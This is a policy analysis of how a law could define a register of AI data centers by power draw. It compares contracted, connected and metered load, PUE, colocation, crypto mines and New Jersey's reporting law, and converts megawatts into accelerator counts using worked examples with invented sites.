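The gap remains after a data center opens. By June 2026, ERCOT (2026) had approved 8,926 MW of large loads to energize. It added up each site's highest draw that month and got 3,966 MW, or 44% of the approved amount.

A data center could draw less power than its approved or installed capacity for several reasons. Developers build in phases, so a campus with approval for 200 MW may have only one hall in use. Engineers leave a margin for the hottest day of the year and for denser servers later. The servers in a hall seldom reach their maximum draw at the same time, and chips sit idle between jobs or until a customer rents them.

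Sites also peak at different times, but this explains very little of the gap between approved and drawn power in Texas. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) reports that in one month the separate site peaks added up to 3,883 MW, while the highest combined draw at any one moment was 3,801 MW, only 2% less. (The slides are from March 2026 but print the year as 2025, apparently a misprint.) The approved total was 9,042 MW, so nearly all of the gap arose because individual sites drew less than their approved loads even at their own peaks.

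Rosenberg and colleagues used meter data from 54 Texas sites to compare each site's power draw with the amount it was authorized to take from the grid. The sites were 28 cloud data centers, 13 crypto mines, seven colocation buildings (which rent space to several customers) and six large AI sites. For sites with at least four and a half years of records, the highest draw so far rose during the first year or two and then leveled off at an average of 40 to 50% of the authorized amount. The peak on an ordinary day was about 20% of the authorized amount for most of the first three years and 30% after five and a half.

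This fits with the 49.8% in ERCOT's forecast, although the two studies cover the same grid and may include some of the same sites. The leveling-off is the more useful finding because ERCOT's sites had opened between 2022 and 2024, and some were probably still filling up when it measured them. The longer records suggest that a typical site stays near half even after it has had time to fill.

The 50% figure is a fair guide to data centers in general but a weak one to the AI sites that matter most for a register, which could behave differently. The published curve pools all types of data center, and a site with four and a half years of data by August 2025 must have opened by early 2021, before the current wave of AI construction. The eight-processor server that the Congressional Research Service described averaged 93% utilization during training, so a campus full of such servers might come much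 closer to its contracted limit, while one that serves users could have quiet hours. No one has yet published the same curve for AI sites alone.

The delay between a site's first use of power and the start of real computing varies as much as size does. Rosenberg and colleagues found a median delay of zero days for the six AI sites, but the slowest took more than two years. Forecasts also depend heavily on start dates. When the team assumed that every Texas project that could plausibly open sooner would open a year early, installed capacity in 2026 rose from 14,650 MW to 30,735 MW.

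A drafter who changes the quantity a threshold measures also has to change the number. If data centers peak at half their contracted capacity, a 50 MW threshold on peak demand catches roughly the same sites as a 100 MW threshold on contracted capacity. In this case, a legislature that changed "contracted capacity" to "peak demand" and kept the same number would double the threshold in practice.

### One campus, seven figures

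The campus in this table is invented. Its developer plans to build only one campus but applies to two utilities in 2027, for 150 MW each. In 2028 it signs with one utility for 100 MW and drops the other request. One hall opens in the middle of each year from 2029 to 2031. Each hall has 40 MW of connected equipment, including 10 MW of standby equipment that runs only if something else fails. Peak draw eventually reaches about half the contracted capacity, as in ERCOT's data. All figures are in megawatts, and bold type marks the first year at or above 50.

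| Year | Requested | Contracted | Connected | Cleared to energize | Highest 15 minutes | Highest hour | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | **150** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | 150 | **100** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2029 | 150 | 100 | 40 | 35 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| 2030 | 150 | 100 | **80** | **70** | 28 | 26 | 17 |
| 2031 | 150 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 46 | 44 | 32 |
| 2032 | 150 | 100 | 120 | 100 | **52** | 49 | 38 |

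A request-based rule registers the campus in 2027, but it also registers a second campus that is never built. A rule based on contracted capacity registers the first campus in 2028, the year before any servers run. Connected load and energized capacity both cross the threshold in 2030, when the second hall opens. The 15-minute peak crosses it in 2032, three years after computing begins. Under the other two definitions, the operator never has to register.

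Connected load is higher than contracted capacity because it includes the standby equipment. The site has 120 MW of equipment wired in but would need only 90 MW to run everything except the spares. An operator with more backup equipment would cross the threshold sooner without having any more computing capacity, so a rule that uses connected load should specify whether spares count. Germany's "non-redundant" wording addresses a similar problem on the supply side.

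Suppose the operator fills the halls with training clusters that peak at 27 MW per hall. The 15-minute peak would be 27 MW in 2029 and 54 MW in 2030, so the site would cross the threshold two years earlier than in the table. If the clusters averaged 90% of their peak, the yearly average would cross it in 2031. The first four columns would stay the same. Measures of draw depend on how heavily the site is used, so they trigger registration fairly promptly for a busy campus but late for a lightly used one.

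### Who holds the evidence, and how an operator could shade it

| Quantity | Who holds the evidence | When it exists | How an operator could lower it | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | Utility, sometimes the grid operator | Often years before opening | Split the campus into smaller applications | Registers projects that nobody builds |
| Contracted | Utility and customer | Usually before the equipment goes in | Spread the load over several agreements, or generate some power on site | Registers sites that are late, half empty or cancelled |
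| Connected | Owner and electrical contractors | As equipment goes in | Label equipment as standby, or leave it unwired until later | Registers small sites with many spares |
| Cleared to energize | Utility or grid operator | Shortly before each phase opens | Ask for approval in small steps | Misses the first phases of a large campus |
| Peak demand | Utility, from the meter | After the first billing period | Cap the draw, or run batteries and generators at the peak | Misses running sites below the line |
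| Yearly average | Utility, from the meter | After a year of operation | Generate power on site, or leave chips idle | Misses new and partly used sites |

Developers now have reason to request more power than they need, because a large request may hold a place on a crowded grid. A register would give some of them a reason to make their requests look smaller. For example, a developer with a 90 MW campus could apply for two 45 MW connections under two company names. ERCOT partly addresses this in its audit by requesting organization charts and ownership documents from affiliated companies. A power trigger could likewise add together all the connections that serve one campus, regardless of which company signs for them.

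Some of these maneuvers require an operator to give up much more than others. Splitting an application takes little more than extra paperwork. Leaving chips idle to hold down a yearly average wastes very expensive hardware, and few operators would do it just to stay off a list. Capping the peak falls in between. An operator whose load only occasionally passes 50 MW could hold it at 49 MW without losing much computing.

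Registering a campus by mistake creates little more than paperwork, but missing one that is running defeats the purpose of the register. If a rule requires only registration, this is a reason to count requested or contracted megawatts, which are known early, as long as someone removes the entries for campuses that won't be built.

### Fifteen minutes, an hour or a year

A rule based on peak demand must state the interval over which the meter averages. Suppose the invented campus draws 52, 49, 48 and 47 MW in four successive quarter-hours. Its 15-minute peak is 52 MW, but its average for the hour is (52 + 49 + 48 + 47) ÷ 4 = 49 MW. If the threshold lies between those two figures, the campus has to register under a rule that uses 15-minute averages but not under one that uses hourly averages.

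The shorter interval catches more sites but is easier to manipulate near the threshold, because a battery can hide a brief peak more easily than a steady load. If a site drew 52 MW for only a quarter-hour, a battery supplying 3 MW for that time would lower the meter reading to 49 MW, using 0.75 MWh. If the site drew 52 MW all day, the same reduction would take 72 MWh.

A site's yearly average is easy to calculate from its bills. A site that uses 438,000 MWh in a year averages 438,000 ÷ 8,760 = 50 MW. Statistical agencies already collect energy data in this form. EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026) reports that Virginia's commercial sales grew by nearly 30 million MWh between 2019 and 2025, an increase of about 3,400 MW in average draw. A battery can't reduce a site's yearly average, because it has to recharge from the same supply and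 loses some energy each time.

Using a yearly figure delays registration. A 60 MW cluster that started at full power on October 1 would use about 132,000 MWh by the end of December, which averages 15 MW over the calendar year. The site would stay off the register until the following year's bills came in, and it could train a model in the meantime.

For a site with steady demand, the choice between a 15-minute and a one-hour interval hardly matters. An ERCOT working group expects large loads to have a high load factor, meaning their average draw is close to their peak (Hanson, Lackey and Warnken (2026), in *July 2026 Update to WMS*). But in the meter data from Rosenberg and colleagues, a typical day's peak was only about half to two-thirds of the highest the site had ever reached, so the look-back period could matter more than the length of the interval.

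ERCOT's totals show the same thing. In April, ERCOT counted each operating site at its all-time peak and got a total of 5.9 GW. In June, the sum of that month's peaks was just under 4 GW, about a third lower. A rule that tests only the latest month could drop a site in a quiet season and add it back a few months later. It would be simpler to count each site's highest reading of the past 12 months, which would keep a site on the register until it had stayed below the threshold for a full year.

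Drafters should avoid measuring sites only when the whole grid peaks, even though planners often use that figure. ERCOT's 2025 forecast assumes that flexible loads, in practice mostly crypto mines, fall to 50% in the summer hours of highest total demand and to 15% in the hours when demand minus wind and solar output is highest. An AI operator that could predict those hours could switch to its own generators and appear much smaller than it was.

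### Is contracted capacity the right figure?

Supporters of a contracted-capacity rule can argue that a register concerns what a site could do rather than what it does today. An operator that has contracted for 100 MW but draws only 30 MW may be able to add chips without asking the utility for more capacity. If registration depended on metered draw, the regulator might learn about the extra computing only after it was running.

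Grid planners reason similarly about their own risks. ERCOT identified four groups of large loads in Texas that could together disconnect more than 3,200 MW during a fault. None of the groups was drawing enough in June 2026 to pose that risk, but they could if every approved site used its full allowance, so ERCOT is planning for it now. In August, it also reported that 17 data centers and crypto mines, with 6,608 MW of planned demand over five years, needed only final approval to energize. A register based on peak demand would list none of them until after they switched on.

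Operators also have a reason not to understate contracted capacity. One that signs for 49 MW when it needs 80 has to find the other 31 MW elsewhere. Overstating it will become expensive in Virginia, where large customers must pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution demand and 60% of their generation demand from January 2027, according to American Action Forum's *Virginia’s New Data Center Electricity Rate Class*. A campus that contracted for 100 MW and drew 30 would still pay for 85 MW of transmission and distribution. Charges like these should make contracted capacity a better guide to what operators intend to build.

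The argument's weak point is that "could" has no date attached. The invented campus has a 100 MW contract in 2028 but no servers, so it could not train anything that year. It could not use its full allowance until 2031, because the third hall did not exist before then. Contracted capacity describes what the site might do after several more years of construction and chip purchases, while connected load and energized capacity are closer to what it could do this month. A regulator who wants early warning should therefore use contracted capacity, but a list based on it will include many empty buildings, which makes it less useful for finding where large clusters are now.

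A contract can also understate a site's capacity if the site generates some of its own power. A campus with a 40 MW contract and 60 MW of turbines could draw up to 100 MW while its contracted figure stayed below the threshold. The word "contracted" also has more than one meaning, and a statute would have to choose one. ERCOT's 2025 forecast used it only for projects with an agreement signed by all parties and a financial commitment. AEP Texas, a utility that reports 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030, uses its own criteria, which include proof of site control, upfront construction funding and disclosure of overlapping requests, according to Data Center Frontier.

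These problems are reasons to adjust the contracted figure rather than replace it. The trigger could be the total power available to a campus, including on-site generation and every agreement held by an affiliated company, once the developer has signed and put money down. The registry entry would record how much capacity has been energized and the highest 15-minute draw of the past year, so that the regulator could tell a building site from a working cluster. A second test, based on measured peak demand from all sources, would catch operators whose agreements were too small or too scattered to reach the threshold.

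Under that rule, the invented campus would enter the register as a planned site in 2028 and become an operating one in 2029, when its first hall opened. The duplicate request would never appear in the register. The developer would also have to report if it cancelled the project. Texas is working out how to handle such changes for its grid. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2026) lists planning-rule amendments, with separate headings for withdrawing all or part of a site's requested or contracted demand and for "non-utilized capacity".

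## Separating AI computing from the rest of the load

Any megawatt threshold a drafter chooses applies to a whole site, and only part of the site's power goes to AI. The two facilities in this table are hypothetical, and both draw 60 MW at the utility's meter.

| Where the power goes (MW) | Cloud campus | Training campus |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical losses | 3 | 3 |
| Cooling | 7 | 5 |
| Storage and network | 8 | 5 |
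| Ordinary servers | 27 | 2 |
| Servers with AI accelerators | 15 | 45 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

The utility's records would look much the same for both, though the training campus has three times as much AI equipment. Meters inside the building can separate the first two rows from the other three. Separating the rows further requires an equipment list or a meter on each hall or rack.

AI servers use some of their power for components other than accelerators. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kW, of which the accelerators use 5.6 kW, at 700 watts each, and ordinary processors, memory and fans use the rest. A rule can count the whole server's power as AI computing, because the accelerators can't run without the other components.

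### Cooling and electrical losses

ARI estimates that 60 to 95% of a data center's energy reaches its IT equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the inverse of that share, so the range corresponds to PUEs of 1.67 to 1.05. The industry breakdown that assigns 40% of energy to servers and a combined 10% to storage and networks implies a PUE of 2. This is above ARI's range, so the breakdown is a poor guide to a large new site.

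Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.52 in the institute's 2026 survey. The average falls to 1.36 when weighted by facility capacity, and new large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. The survey asks each operator about its largest data center (Dietrich and Donnellan, *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size*, 2025), so even the unweighted average leaves out many of the small server rooms that operators also run.

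The lowest power usage effectiveness (PUE) figures come from companies that design their own buildings. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* reports a PUE of 1.09 for the company's whole fleet over the latest twelve months in its 2026 table, and 1.04 for a campus in Lancaster, Ohio. Google measured these figures itself, and the fleet average includes only sites that have reached stable operation.

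Under a 50 MW threshold on total load, PUE determines how much IT equipment a site can run before its operator has to register:

| PUE | Source of the figure | IT load at 50 MW total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.52 | Uptime Institute, survey average | 32.9 MW |
| 1.36 | Uptime Institute, weighted by capacity | 36.8 MW |
| 1.30 | Uptime Institute, upper figure for new large sites | 38.5 MW |
| 1.09 | Google, whole fleet | 45.9 MW |
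| 1.04 | Google, Lancaster campus | 48.1 MW |

A site with 34 MW of IT equipment and a PUE of 1.52 draws 51.7 MW in total and has to register. A site with 45 MW of IT equipment and a PUE of 1.09 draws 49.1 MW and does not have to register, although its IT load is about a third larger. This is a problem for an AI register because the efficient sites are mostly the big new ones where AI companies are likely to put their clusters. An operator slightly above the threshold could also leave the register by installing better chillers, without removing any chips.

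### The same chips in Nevada and Finland

A site's total load also changes with the weather. Google publishes PUE by campus and quarter, and the PUE of its campus in Storey County, Nevada, varies more than most. The table applies the 2025 figures for that campus and for one in Hamina, Finland, to a hypothetical data center whose IT equipment draws a constant 44 MW.

| Quarter of 2025 | PUE, Nevada | Total load | PUE, Finland | Total load |
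|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.09 | 48.0 MW | 1.09 | 48.0 MW |
| Second | 1.16 | 51.0 MW | 1.09 | 48.0 MW |
| Third | 1.22 | 53.7 MW | 1.10 | 48.4 MW |
| Fourth | 1.11 | 48.8 MW | 1.09 | 48.0 MW |

In Nevada the data center is above 50 MW from April to September and below it for the rest of the year, while in Finland it never reaches 50 MW. The quarterly figures average out the hottest afternoons, so a rule based on the 15-minute peak would probably show a wider gap. Hot climates don't always cause a seasonal swing. One of Google's two Singapore facilities had a PUE between 1.12 and 1.13 all year, higher than Finland's but just as steady.

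Cooling design also affects total load. Evaporating water takes less electricity than running chillers, and *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a summary of research that Amazon Web Services funded, notes that using water on site can often lower PUE. If a drought led an operator to switch to dry cooling, the data center's total load could cross a threshold with no change in computing.

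A half-empty building can also have a high PUE, because some of the cooling and electrical equipment runs no matter how many servers are in use. In Google's 2026 table, four sites have less than twelve months of data, and two of them, in London and Mesa, Arizona, have quarterly PUEs of 1.26 and 1.22. Partial occupancy may be the reason, though Google doesn't explain the figures.

A threshold on IT load avoids most of these problems, and the EU and the UK bill both use one. A site can still lower its IT load slightly while running the same chips by changing from air to liquid cooling, because the fans inside a server count as IT equipment but the pumps in a building's cooling plant do not.

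### Rented halls and cloud campuses

IT load still combines AI servers with all other IT equipment, and in a colocation building, where tenants bring their own servers, there may be no single company that can separate the two. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* notes that colocation operators typically control only the building and have to cool equipment of varying density. An operator therefore needs to know how much power and cooling each tenant requires, but not what the tenant's servers compute.

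The landlord may still have a good clue from a tenant's requests, since a tenant that asks for liquid cooling and very dense racks is more likely to be running accelerators than one with ordinary racks. But the landlord can't tell from this whether the tenant trains models, serves them to users or simulates the weather.

A register could divide the reporting duty between landlords and tenants. The landlord would report the building's total load and the IT power supplied to each tenant, and any tenant supplied with more than a set amount would declare how much of it goes to servers with accelerators. Without the tenants' declarations, the register could list a 100 MW building without showing that one tenant had a 30 MW AI cluster in it. The landlord's report would give the regulator an independent figure to check those declarations against.

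Cloud companies are better placed to separate AI computing from other loads because they own the servers and know which ones contain accelerators. But their public reports rarely give this breakdown. ARI cites a 2024 finding that among thirteen major operators of AI data centers, only Google disclosed how much electricity its AI hardware used. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers separately from the rest of the company. ARI notes that Amazon's published total could include its grocery stores and warehouses.

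A cloud campus can hold a very large AI cluster even if AI servers use a minority of its IT load. If they use 30% of a 250 MW IT load, they draw 75 MW, more than the 45 MW at the hypothetical training campus.

### Cryptocurrency mines and other steady loads

Cryptocurrency mines are the most troublesome of the facilities that resemble an AI data center from the outside. A mine is a building full of computers that repeat one calculation around the clock to earn digital currency. Like an AI cluster, it needs a big grid connection and gives off a lot of heat.

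Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2024 EIA count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The largest has 500 MW and the average is 75 MW, so many would probably exceed a 50 MW threshold. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI-oriented data centers in the United States had a capacity of 9.2 GW in 2024. The two estimates use different methods, but they suggest that a register based on power alone could have listed roughly as much mining capacity as AI capacity that year. Mining's share of the register should fall, because Xie and colleagues expect US AI capacity to reach 35.3 GW by 2030 if developers carry out their published plans.

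An inspector inside the building could quickly tell a cryptocurrency mine from an AI data center, since most large mines use chips that perform only one calculation and can't train a model. But a mine also has a large working grid connection, which is what AI developers most want. If the owner replaced the mining machines with AI servers, the monthly electricity bill might change very little. A register that exempts mines should therefore tie the exemption to the equipment rather than the address, and require owners to report when the equipment changes.

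Koopmanschap and Barten list other customers with large continuous loads, including smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses. These are less of a problem for a register. A regulator can usually identify a paper mill from its name or business records, while a company that runs a building full of computers may describe it only as a data center.

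Conventional data centers are the remaining type of load that could be mistaken for AI data centers, though most used to be small enough to rule out by size. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) reports that most data centers built in the past were 1 to 2 MW or less. Size is becoming a less reliable way to tell the two apart. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), 24% of surveyed facilities had at least 30 MW of IT capacity, twice the share in 2023. AI probably accounts for some of the growth, but the survey doesn't show how much.

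### What the load looks like over time

A utility's records show when a customer uses power as well as how much. An office building's demand rises in the morning and falls at night. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computing facility's load as high and continuous, with little change between day and night, and they consider whether inspectors could search utility records for that pattern.

Researchers have found that utility power records become less useful for identifying AI data centers as facilities get smaller. A continuous 10 MW load stands out in a utility's records, but it could belong to a mine, a factory or any of an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers of that size worldwide. At 1 MW, the candidates also include supermarkets, hotels and cold-storage warehouses. At 100 kW, the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of similar size. The researchers conclude that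 load size alone cannot show that a site is used for AI, though power records can support other evidence such as satellite images. The method also needs the utility's cooperation and fails if the site generates its own electricity.

ARI, by contrast, describes an AI data center's load as fluctuating rapidly during training, when demand can jump or fall in less than a second as the system alternates between computing and saving its progress. During inference, the load is lower and steadier, and it follows users' activity.

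The two descriptions are compatible because they concern different lengths of time. For example, a cluster might draw 45 MW for nine seconds, drop to 15 MW for one second, and repeat. Its average would be (45 × 9 + 15 × 1) ÷ 10 = 42 MW over every ten-second cycle, and therefore over every quarter-hour, so the billing meter would record a steady 42 MW. Only an instrument that takes many readings per second would show the drops.

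ARI reports that most large loads lack real-time monitoring, so investigators have had to rely on recordings from nearby points on the grid. The fault recorders in NERC's draft standard CLO-003 could improve monitoring.

The evidence for using power swings to identify AI computing is also thin. ARI gives no measurements from a named cluster, and it raises the subject to help grid planners, who only need to know that swings occur. A regulator would need to know how often training produces a recognizable pattern and how often other computing does the same. The Congressional Research Service's measurement can't answer this because it covers one eight-processor server, not thousands of servers pausing together. A training site could also use batteries to smooth out the swings, and grid operators have good reason to want that.

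Cryptocurrency mines may be easier to identify from their power use over a whole season. ERCOT's forecast assumes that flexible loads, mostly mines, cut their use sharply when the grid is short of power, which is also when electricity tends to be expensive. A site that kept running through all of those hours would be less likely to be a mine, but it could still be an ordinary data center. An AI operator with its own generators could also look like a mine by drawing less from the grid during those hours.

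Some researchers avoid the problem by buying a classification. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026), a study of how AI affects power systems, classifies data centers by primary use with labels from Aterio, the data company whose figures NERC used. A regulator could start from the same list, but would need to know how Aterio assigns the labels before imposing a legal duty on anyone. The labels can also miss a large AI cluster in a building used mostly for something else.

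### Separate meters for IT equipment

New Jersey now requires operators to disclose part of the breakdown. Governor Mikie Sherrill signed the law on August 27, 2026, and it applies to nearly every data center in the state, regardless of size (McKillop and McGowan, 2026, *New Jersey Enacts Water and Energy Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*). Operators must report every six months, and those already open for a year had to file by late November.

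As introduced, the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 3379* (2026) requires operators to report total energy use, including energy for cooling, and the energy use of IT equipment. Operators measure IT energy use at every uninterruptible power system that supplies IT equipment. Subtracting it from the total leaves cooling, electrical losses and small loads such as lighting. The State of New Jersey's summary of the law lists cooling energy among the items operators report, but the introduced text does not list it separately.

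The figures are in kilowatt-hours, so a regulator would have to convert them to average power. Six months is about 4,380 hours, so a site whose IT equipment used 43.8 million kWh in that time averaged 10 MW. The introduced text asks for "annual" IT consumption in a half-yearly report, an error that anyone copying the wording should correct. Dividing a full year's energy by the hours in six months would double the site's apparent size.

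Measuring at the battery backup system is practical because the equipment is already installed between the building's supply and the servers. However, it would miss servers that run without battery backup. An operator might run training servers this way, since a training job can resume from its last saved point after an outage. A definition for an AI register should therefore explicitly include servers without battery backup.

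The law also requires 60 days' notice before a substantial change in operations or technology that would alter the reported information. That could cover replacing ordinary servers with accelerators, if the swap would change the reported energy figures.

Ben Dziobek of the Climate Revolution Action Network objected that companies could report without independent verification or an audit, according to Nieto-Munoz (2026), in *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use*. Regulators can check the reported total against the utility's bill, at least for power from the grid, but the IT figure comes only from the operator. The reports can also show New Jersey how much power the IT equipment uses, but not whether any of it is used for AI.

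### "Primarily", "dedicated" or a minimum AI load

The law can require operators to report how much of their computing is AI. Drafters could adapt NERC's "primarily contains" test, which doesn't separate AI from other computing, to cover sites whose IT load is mostly AI. They could also use the narrower phrase "dedicated to" from Executive Order 14318, or require an operator to register once its AI servers reach a set number of megawatts, whatever else is in the building.

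The following table compares three tests on four invented sites. The 20 MW minimum is only an illustration.

| Site | Total load | AI servers | Total load of at least 50 MW | AI is most of the IT load | AI servers of at least 20 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training campus | 60 MW | 45 MW | Registers | Registers | Registers |
| Large cloud campus | 300 MW | 75 MW | Registers | Exempt | Registers |
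| Small AI site | 12 MW | 9 MW | Exempt | Registers | Exempt |
| Cryptocurrency mine | 60 MW | None | Registers | Exempt | Exempt |

A test based on AI's share of the load would exclude the cloud campus, even though it has the most AI equipment of the four sites. Adding a size requirement would remove the small site but still exclude the cloud campus. A share test also gives an operator a reason to add ordinary servers to the same building, or to place a cluster inside a larger campus, where it becomes a minority of the load. A "dedicated to" test is weaker still, because a few racks of other work could let the operator argue that the site isn't dedicated to any one use.

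The minimum AI load gives the right result for all four, but the regulator depends on the operator for the number. The definition should also specify whether the load is the rated power of the AI servers or their measured draw. Rated power suits a register better because it includes idle servers and an auditor can check it against purchase records.

I would not use the minimum by itself to find sites, since nobody outside the building can observe it.

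A utility can confirm a site's total load but not its AI load, so the two measures work better together. Operators of sites above a total-load threshold would have to report their AI load, and only sites with enough AI load would stay on the register.

### Rack density, liquid cooling and a classifier

If an operator doesn't say whether it runs AI, a regulator could treat high power per rack or liquid cooling as some evidence that it does. AI servers concentrate a lot of power in each rack, and many need liquid cooling because air can't carry the heat away fast enough.

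High-density IT equipment is not conclusive evidence of AI computing. In Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 52% of respondents had built or upgraded space for such equipment in the past year. Respondents most often named ordinary business software as a reason for high-density deployments, at 59%. A register that treated every high-density hall as an AI site would include many that run payroll and databases.

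Combining several features should work better, and Xie and colleagues did this on a large scale. They compiled a worldwide inventory of 9,946 data centers from operators' websites, government and utility records, and other public sources. They confirmed AI at 181 of them through direct evidence, such as an announcement of AI hardware.

For the rest, they used a method that Xie and Suh had published earlier in 2026. A machine-learning model compared the confirmed sites with the others on six features:

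- power capacity
- rack density
- type of cooling system
- use of liquid cooling
- PUE
- size of the facility

The researchers turned the patterns the model found into threshold rules that combined different kinds of features. They tested the rules on companies whose sites the model had not seen. They measured success by enrichment, which is the share of confirmed AI sites among those a rule selects, divided by the share in the whole test group. If 2% of the test group and 10% of the selected sites were confirmed AI sites, the enrichment would be 5.

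That measure shows whether a rule points in the right direction, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate. In the example, 90% of the selected sites have no confirmed AI, and some of those may run AI without having announced it. Xie and colleagues leave such sites unresolved instead of labeling them non-AI, and they describe the model as a screen that raises the concentration of evidence rather than a definitive classifier.

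They also give each borderline site a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the share of 5,000 runs, each with small random changes, in which the site lands in the AI group. A site that lands there in 3,000 runs gets a weight of 0.6. A regulator would be misusing that weight by reading it as a 60% chance that the site is an AI site, or as the share of the site's electricity that AI uses.

The method is also less suited to enforcement because the model learned from sites whose operators had disclosed what they were building, and a company avoiding a register would disclose as little as possible. A regulator with legal power to demand rack densities and cooling plans would have better data than the researchers did, but would still need to test the rules on sites whose contents inspectors had verified.

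### How many flagged sites would be false alarms

Even an accurate screen produces many false alarms when AI sites are rare. Xie and colleagues expect 391 of the facilities they identified, or 4%, to be AI-oriented by 2030, which is roughly 400 in 10,000. Among 10,000 data centers, a screen that flagged 90% of AI sites and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would flag 360 AI sites and 960 other facilities. Both rates are hypothetical, since the published study gives neither.

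The screen flags 400 × 0.9 = 360 AI sites and misses 40. It also flags 9,600 × 0.1 = 960 other sites, so 73% of the 1,320 flagged sites are false alarms. To cut that share to 50%, the screen would have to flag fewer than 4% of the other sites.

Applying a power threshold before the screen considerably reduces the share of flags that are false alarms, because AI sites tend to be large. In Xie and colleagues' projection, the 4% of facilities that are AI-oriented have 29% of the world's data center capacity. If 1,000 of the 10,000 sites exceed the threshold and 300 of those are AI sites, the same screen flags 270 of the AI sites and 70 of the 700 others, so only 21% of the flags are false alarms. However, the screen never examines the 100 AI sites below the threshold.

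Whether 960 false alarms is too many depends on what the regulator does after a flag. If the regulator sends a letter asking the operator to declare its AI load, most recipients can answer in an afternoon. If a flag leads to an inspection or a presumption that the operator has broken the law, the screen would be hard to defend, because about three in four flags are wrong.

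## Converting megawatts into computing capacity as chips improve

Once a regulator has an estimate of how much of a site's power goes to AI servers, it can work out how many accelerators the site could run and how fast they could compute:

accelerators = facility power × AI share ÷ PUE ÷ power per installed accelerator

computing capacity = accelerators × peak FLOP/s of each accelerator

The AI share is the fraction of the IT load that goes to AI servers. Take a 50 MW facility with a PUE of 1.2, an AI share of 80%, and servers that draw 10.2 kW for eight H100s:

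- The IT load is 50 ÷ 1.2 = 41.7 MW.
- AI servers get 80% of that, or 33.3 MW.
- Each chip and its share of the server draw 10.2 ÷ 8 = 1.275 kW.
- The facility can run 33,333 ÷ 1.275, or about 26,100 chips.
- An H100 performs just under 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the total is about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Estimating from the GPUs' share of power gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that GPUs account for about 40% of the power in AI data centers. At 50 MW, that is 20 MW, enough to run about 28,600 chips at 700 watts each. The formula gives the same number with an AI share of 87%, so 80% is a reasonable assumption for a site built for AI.

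### How uncertain each term is

If the 50 MW is a contracted figure, the formula gives the number of chips the site could power, which may be about twice the number it is running. Misjudging the AI share of the IT load can cause a larger error. A cloud campus that used 30% of its IT load for AI would have 9,800 accelerators.

PUE has a smaller effect. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. Using 1.4 in the example lowers the count from 26,100 to 22,400.

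The power per installed accelerator has to be the chip's share of its server's total power draw. Dividing by the H100's own 700-watt rating instead would give 47,600 chips, almost twice the correct number.

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. An H100 reaches about 990 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) in a 16-bit format and 1,979 in an 8-bit one. Epoch AI gets the 8-bit figure by halving Nvidia's specification of 3,958, which assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some multiplications. If a law specifies only "FLOP/s", an operator near the threshold could cut its reported capacity by three-quarters by using the lowest of these figures instead of the highest.

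Because these uncertainties compound, the estimated capacity of a 50 MW site ranges from 15,400 H100s (with an AI share of 60%, a PUE of 1.4 and 1.39 kW per chip) to 33,900 (with an AI share of 95%, a PUE of 1.1 and 1.275 kW per chip). A regulator that knows only the site's total load, and that it was built for AI, should treat this estimate as accurate to within a factor of about two.

### Why published rules of thumb disagree

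Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100s is 1 kW per chip, which is less than the servers alone would draw. Another figure, 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, is 1.3 kW per chip, which is the server's rated power per chip, rounded up. Neither figure includes cooling.

| What the figure covers | kW per H100 | MW for 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| The chip alone | 0.70 | 70 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure | 1.00 | 100 |
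| The chip's share of its server | 1.275 | 127.5 |
| All IT equipment at Colossus 1, September 2024 | 1.39 | 139 |
| Servers plus cooling and losses, at a PUE of 1.2 | 1.53 | 153 |
| Whole facility, with an 80% AI share as well | 1.91 | 191 |

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, a site built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 139 MW of IT power when it held 100,000 H100s. This estimate is a useful check because xAI disclosed the number of chips, whereas Epoch has to infer it at most other sites.

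If a drafter wants to cover clusters of 100,000 H100s, using the 100 MW figure as a threshold on total facility load would also cover many smaller clusters. A threshold of 191 MW would be closer to the intention, but it would miss a site with the same cluster and a larger AI share. A rule meant to catch every such cluster should set the threshold at 153 MW or less.

### The 2023 estimate and what it would say now

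In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) made an early attempt to relate megawatts to the ability to train large models. They called power capacity one of the most useful proxies for computing capacity because operators rarely publish the performance of their hardware. But they warned that chips improve and that hardware age varies between sites. They estimated that a typical new data center of about 20 MW could host around 16,000 H100s.

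Pilz and Heim described their estimate as simplified. They divided 20 MW by the server's 10.2 kW and multiplied by eight, the number of H100s per server. This leaves no power for cooling, although their definition of capacity includes it. At a PUE of 1.2, the count falls from about 15,700 to about 13,100. They also thought that AI clusters at the time were most likely to be at sites of 10 to 100 MW. Their example was Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer with a capacity of about 10 MW and around 13,000 A100s, the generation before the H100.

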